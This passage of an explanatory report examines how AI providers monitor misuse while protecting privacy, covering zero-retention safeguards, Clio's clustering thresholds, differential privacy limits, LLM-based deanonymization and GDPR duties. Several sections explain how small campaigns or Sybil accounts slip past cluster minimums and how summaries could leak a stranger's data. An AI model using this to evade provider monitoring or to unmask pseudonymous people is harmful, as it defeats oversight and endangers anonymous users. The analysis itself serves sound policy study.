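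Many customers in regulated industries objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies that let another firm hold their data have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Some also restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and an AI company's reviewers would not qualify. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the rule might deter privacy-conscious users, some of whom may have legitimate reasons for caution.

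Both companies have since proposed systems in which software reads stored content but their staff do not. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. In both, a business can keep its content in its own cloud storage while the provider's software looks for patterns across interactions. "Zero retention" then means that the provider doesn't hold the records, though they still exist. The Stack points out that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

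The two systems differ in who receives the alarm. OpenAI receives the type and severity of the suspected misuse, without the content, and can use them to decide on enforcement. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This works well for a bank with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but it would work badly for a customer like the research platform, whose operator would receive the warnings about its own users. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, which should exclude some such operators, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it would handle a customer that ignored a flag.

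Separate storage may also make it harder to link accounts across customers. If an actor uses keys stolen from 20 customers, each customer's store contains only part of the campaign. The provider's software would have to compare data from all 20, and neither company explained in its announcement whether it will do that. A possible compromise is to compare only scores and a few identity signals, and leave the content in each customer's store.

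### Clusters that hide individuals

A provider can also protect individuals by showing its staff only broad patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic's system for studying use across many customers does this:

1. A model describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The system turns these descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
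3. It discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model writes a summary of each remaining cluster, and a further check removes summaries that contain private information.

In an internal audit of 5,000 conversations, Clio's final clusters contained no private information. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. But Clio's definition of private information includes anything that identifies a small organization, such as a business with 15 people, and many of the actors a provider wants to find are no larger than that.

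The effect on small campaigns depends on the minimum cluster size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that Clio would remove. If the minimum also included 50 accounts, Clio would remove a cluster containing only the 29 accounts of the person in Bangladesh, however many fabricated stories they produced. Zhipu's alleged 273 accounts would meet the account minimum.

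The 29 accounts might instead end up in a cluster with hundreds of ordinary news writers. That cluster would be large enough to keep, but its summary would describe what most of its members do, so the campaign could go unnoticed there too.

Because the rule counts accounts, it treats a single actor with 60 Sybil accounts as 60 people. This helps a provider find such networks, but it also weakens the privacy protection. Someone with 49 accounts could try to create a cluster containing one stranger, then learn about the stranger from the summary if they could see it.

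Tamkin and colleagues say formal privacy guarantees are difficult to give for rich text summaries. One such guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much one account can affect the output. Adding an account can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Adding k accounts can multiply that probability by at most e^(kε).

If ε is 0.1 and the system raises an alarm in 1% of harmless weeks, its chance of detecting a campaign run from one additional account is at most 1.1%. The limit rises to 18% for 29 accounts, and for 273 the formula gives no useful limit. A system this private can therefore find large networks but can't reliably find a lone offender, because it gives that person the same protection as everyone else.

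In Anthropic's later work on computer use, by contrast, the summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe usually cover a single user. They can therefore reveal a lone offender, but they also give reviewers a report on one person's activity.

### Identifying people by what they write

Deleting names and payment details doesn't make stored conversations anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model agent pseudonymous text and internet access, and it identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interview study with high precision. The researchers report that the same work would take a human investigator hours.

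They also built a version that compares two large collections of pseudonymous profiles. A model first extracts details that may help identify each author. The system then uses embeddings to find likely matches, and a model examines the best candidates to reject false ones. In one test, the researchers split a Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the two.

That test is much like linking an old account to its replacement after a ban. A provider could use the method when a fraudster changes cards, devices and network addresses but keeps writing about the same projects. The provider may have an advantage, because people often paste into prompts documents they would never post on a public forum. Prompts would contain much less identifying information if the actor generated them with a program or relayed other people's requests.

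A government could use the same method to match a dissident's anonymous account with an account in their own name. There is demand for such tools. Anthropic says it banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iranian security agencies. One unit used Claude to build tools that identified users of messaging services. The other analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

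More accurate matching makes a provider less likely to ban a stranger by mistake, but it puts people who need to stay anonymous in more danger, because a correct match exposes them. Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer assume that identifying them is too much trouble. A provider that builds a matching tool should therefore limit who can search with it and record each search, as Anthropic does when its staff read retained conversations.

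Some people in a provider's records never chose to be its customers. Anthropic says Chinese developers relayed conversations to Claude that contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of end users in at least a dozen languages. Many of those people thought they were using a different model, so they had no reason to read Anthropic's privacy terms.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about identifiable people, so it applies to company secrets only when they also concern a person. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements is therefore too broad. The GDPR doesn't set a maximum number of days for security records, and storing personal data for 30 days can be lawful if the provider can justify it.

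Linking accounts and scoring their behaviour will usually count as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or location. A provider would probably justify this by its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's rights. Recitals 47 and 49, which explain the law's purpose, recognize fraud prevention and network security as such interests, but only for processing that is strictly necessary.

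Several other rules affect the choice of what to store and link:

- **Minimization and storage limits:** A provider should keep no more than it needs, for no longer than it needs. If scores are enough to detect a kind of misuse, it will have trouble justifying years of content.
- **Sensitive data:** Health, religion and political opinions have extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to process them. This is a problem for any monitor that stores conversations, because people discuss all three with AI models.
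- **Openness and objection:** People can generally ask what a company holds about them and object to its use. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.
- **Automated decisions:** With some exceptions, a company may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects by software alone. An automatic ban could qualify if someone's livelihood depends on the account. Even where an exception applies on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human review.

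The law also distinguishes a company that decides why and how to use data from one that only processes it for a customer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company as the processor for its own API, while Amazon is the processor for Claude on Bedrock. A processor that links accounts across customers for its own security will probably be responsible for that use itself. Anthropic and Amazon would need a legal basis for combining their records, even if one actor were using both routes.

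### Sharing indicators with other companies

When companies share identifiers linked to abuse, they can detect a campaign that is too small to notice at any one company, but the loss of privacy depends on which identifiers they share. Anthropic published the dating-app studio's web domains and gave other details directly to Apple and Google. Other companies learn little about innocent people from a domain that serves only a fraudulent app. A network address may belong to thousands of subscribers, and an email address or payment card usually identifies one person.

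Hashing an email address doesn't solve the privacy problem, because a company that receives the hash can hash its own customers' addresses in the same way and look for a match, which is why the hash is shared. The hash is still personal data for that company, so the sender and the recipient both need a legal basis, and sending it outside the EU requires further safeguards.

Sharing a label such as "fraudster" is riskier than sharing the address alone, because the receiving company may act on the label without seeing the evidence. If five companies ban a customer because of one mistaken link, the customer loses access to all five. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a provider that shares suspicion scores.

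The GDPR generally requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A provider that overturns a ban on appeal should therefore withdraw any indicator it shared because of that ban, and it can do so only if it has recorded who received the indicator.
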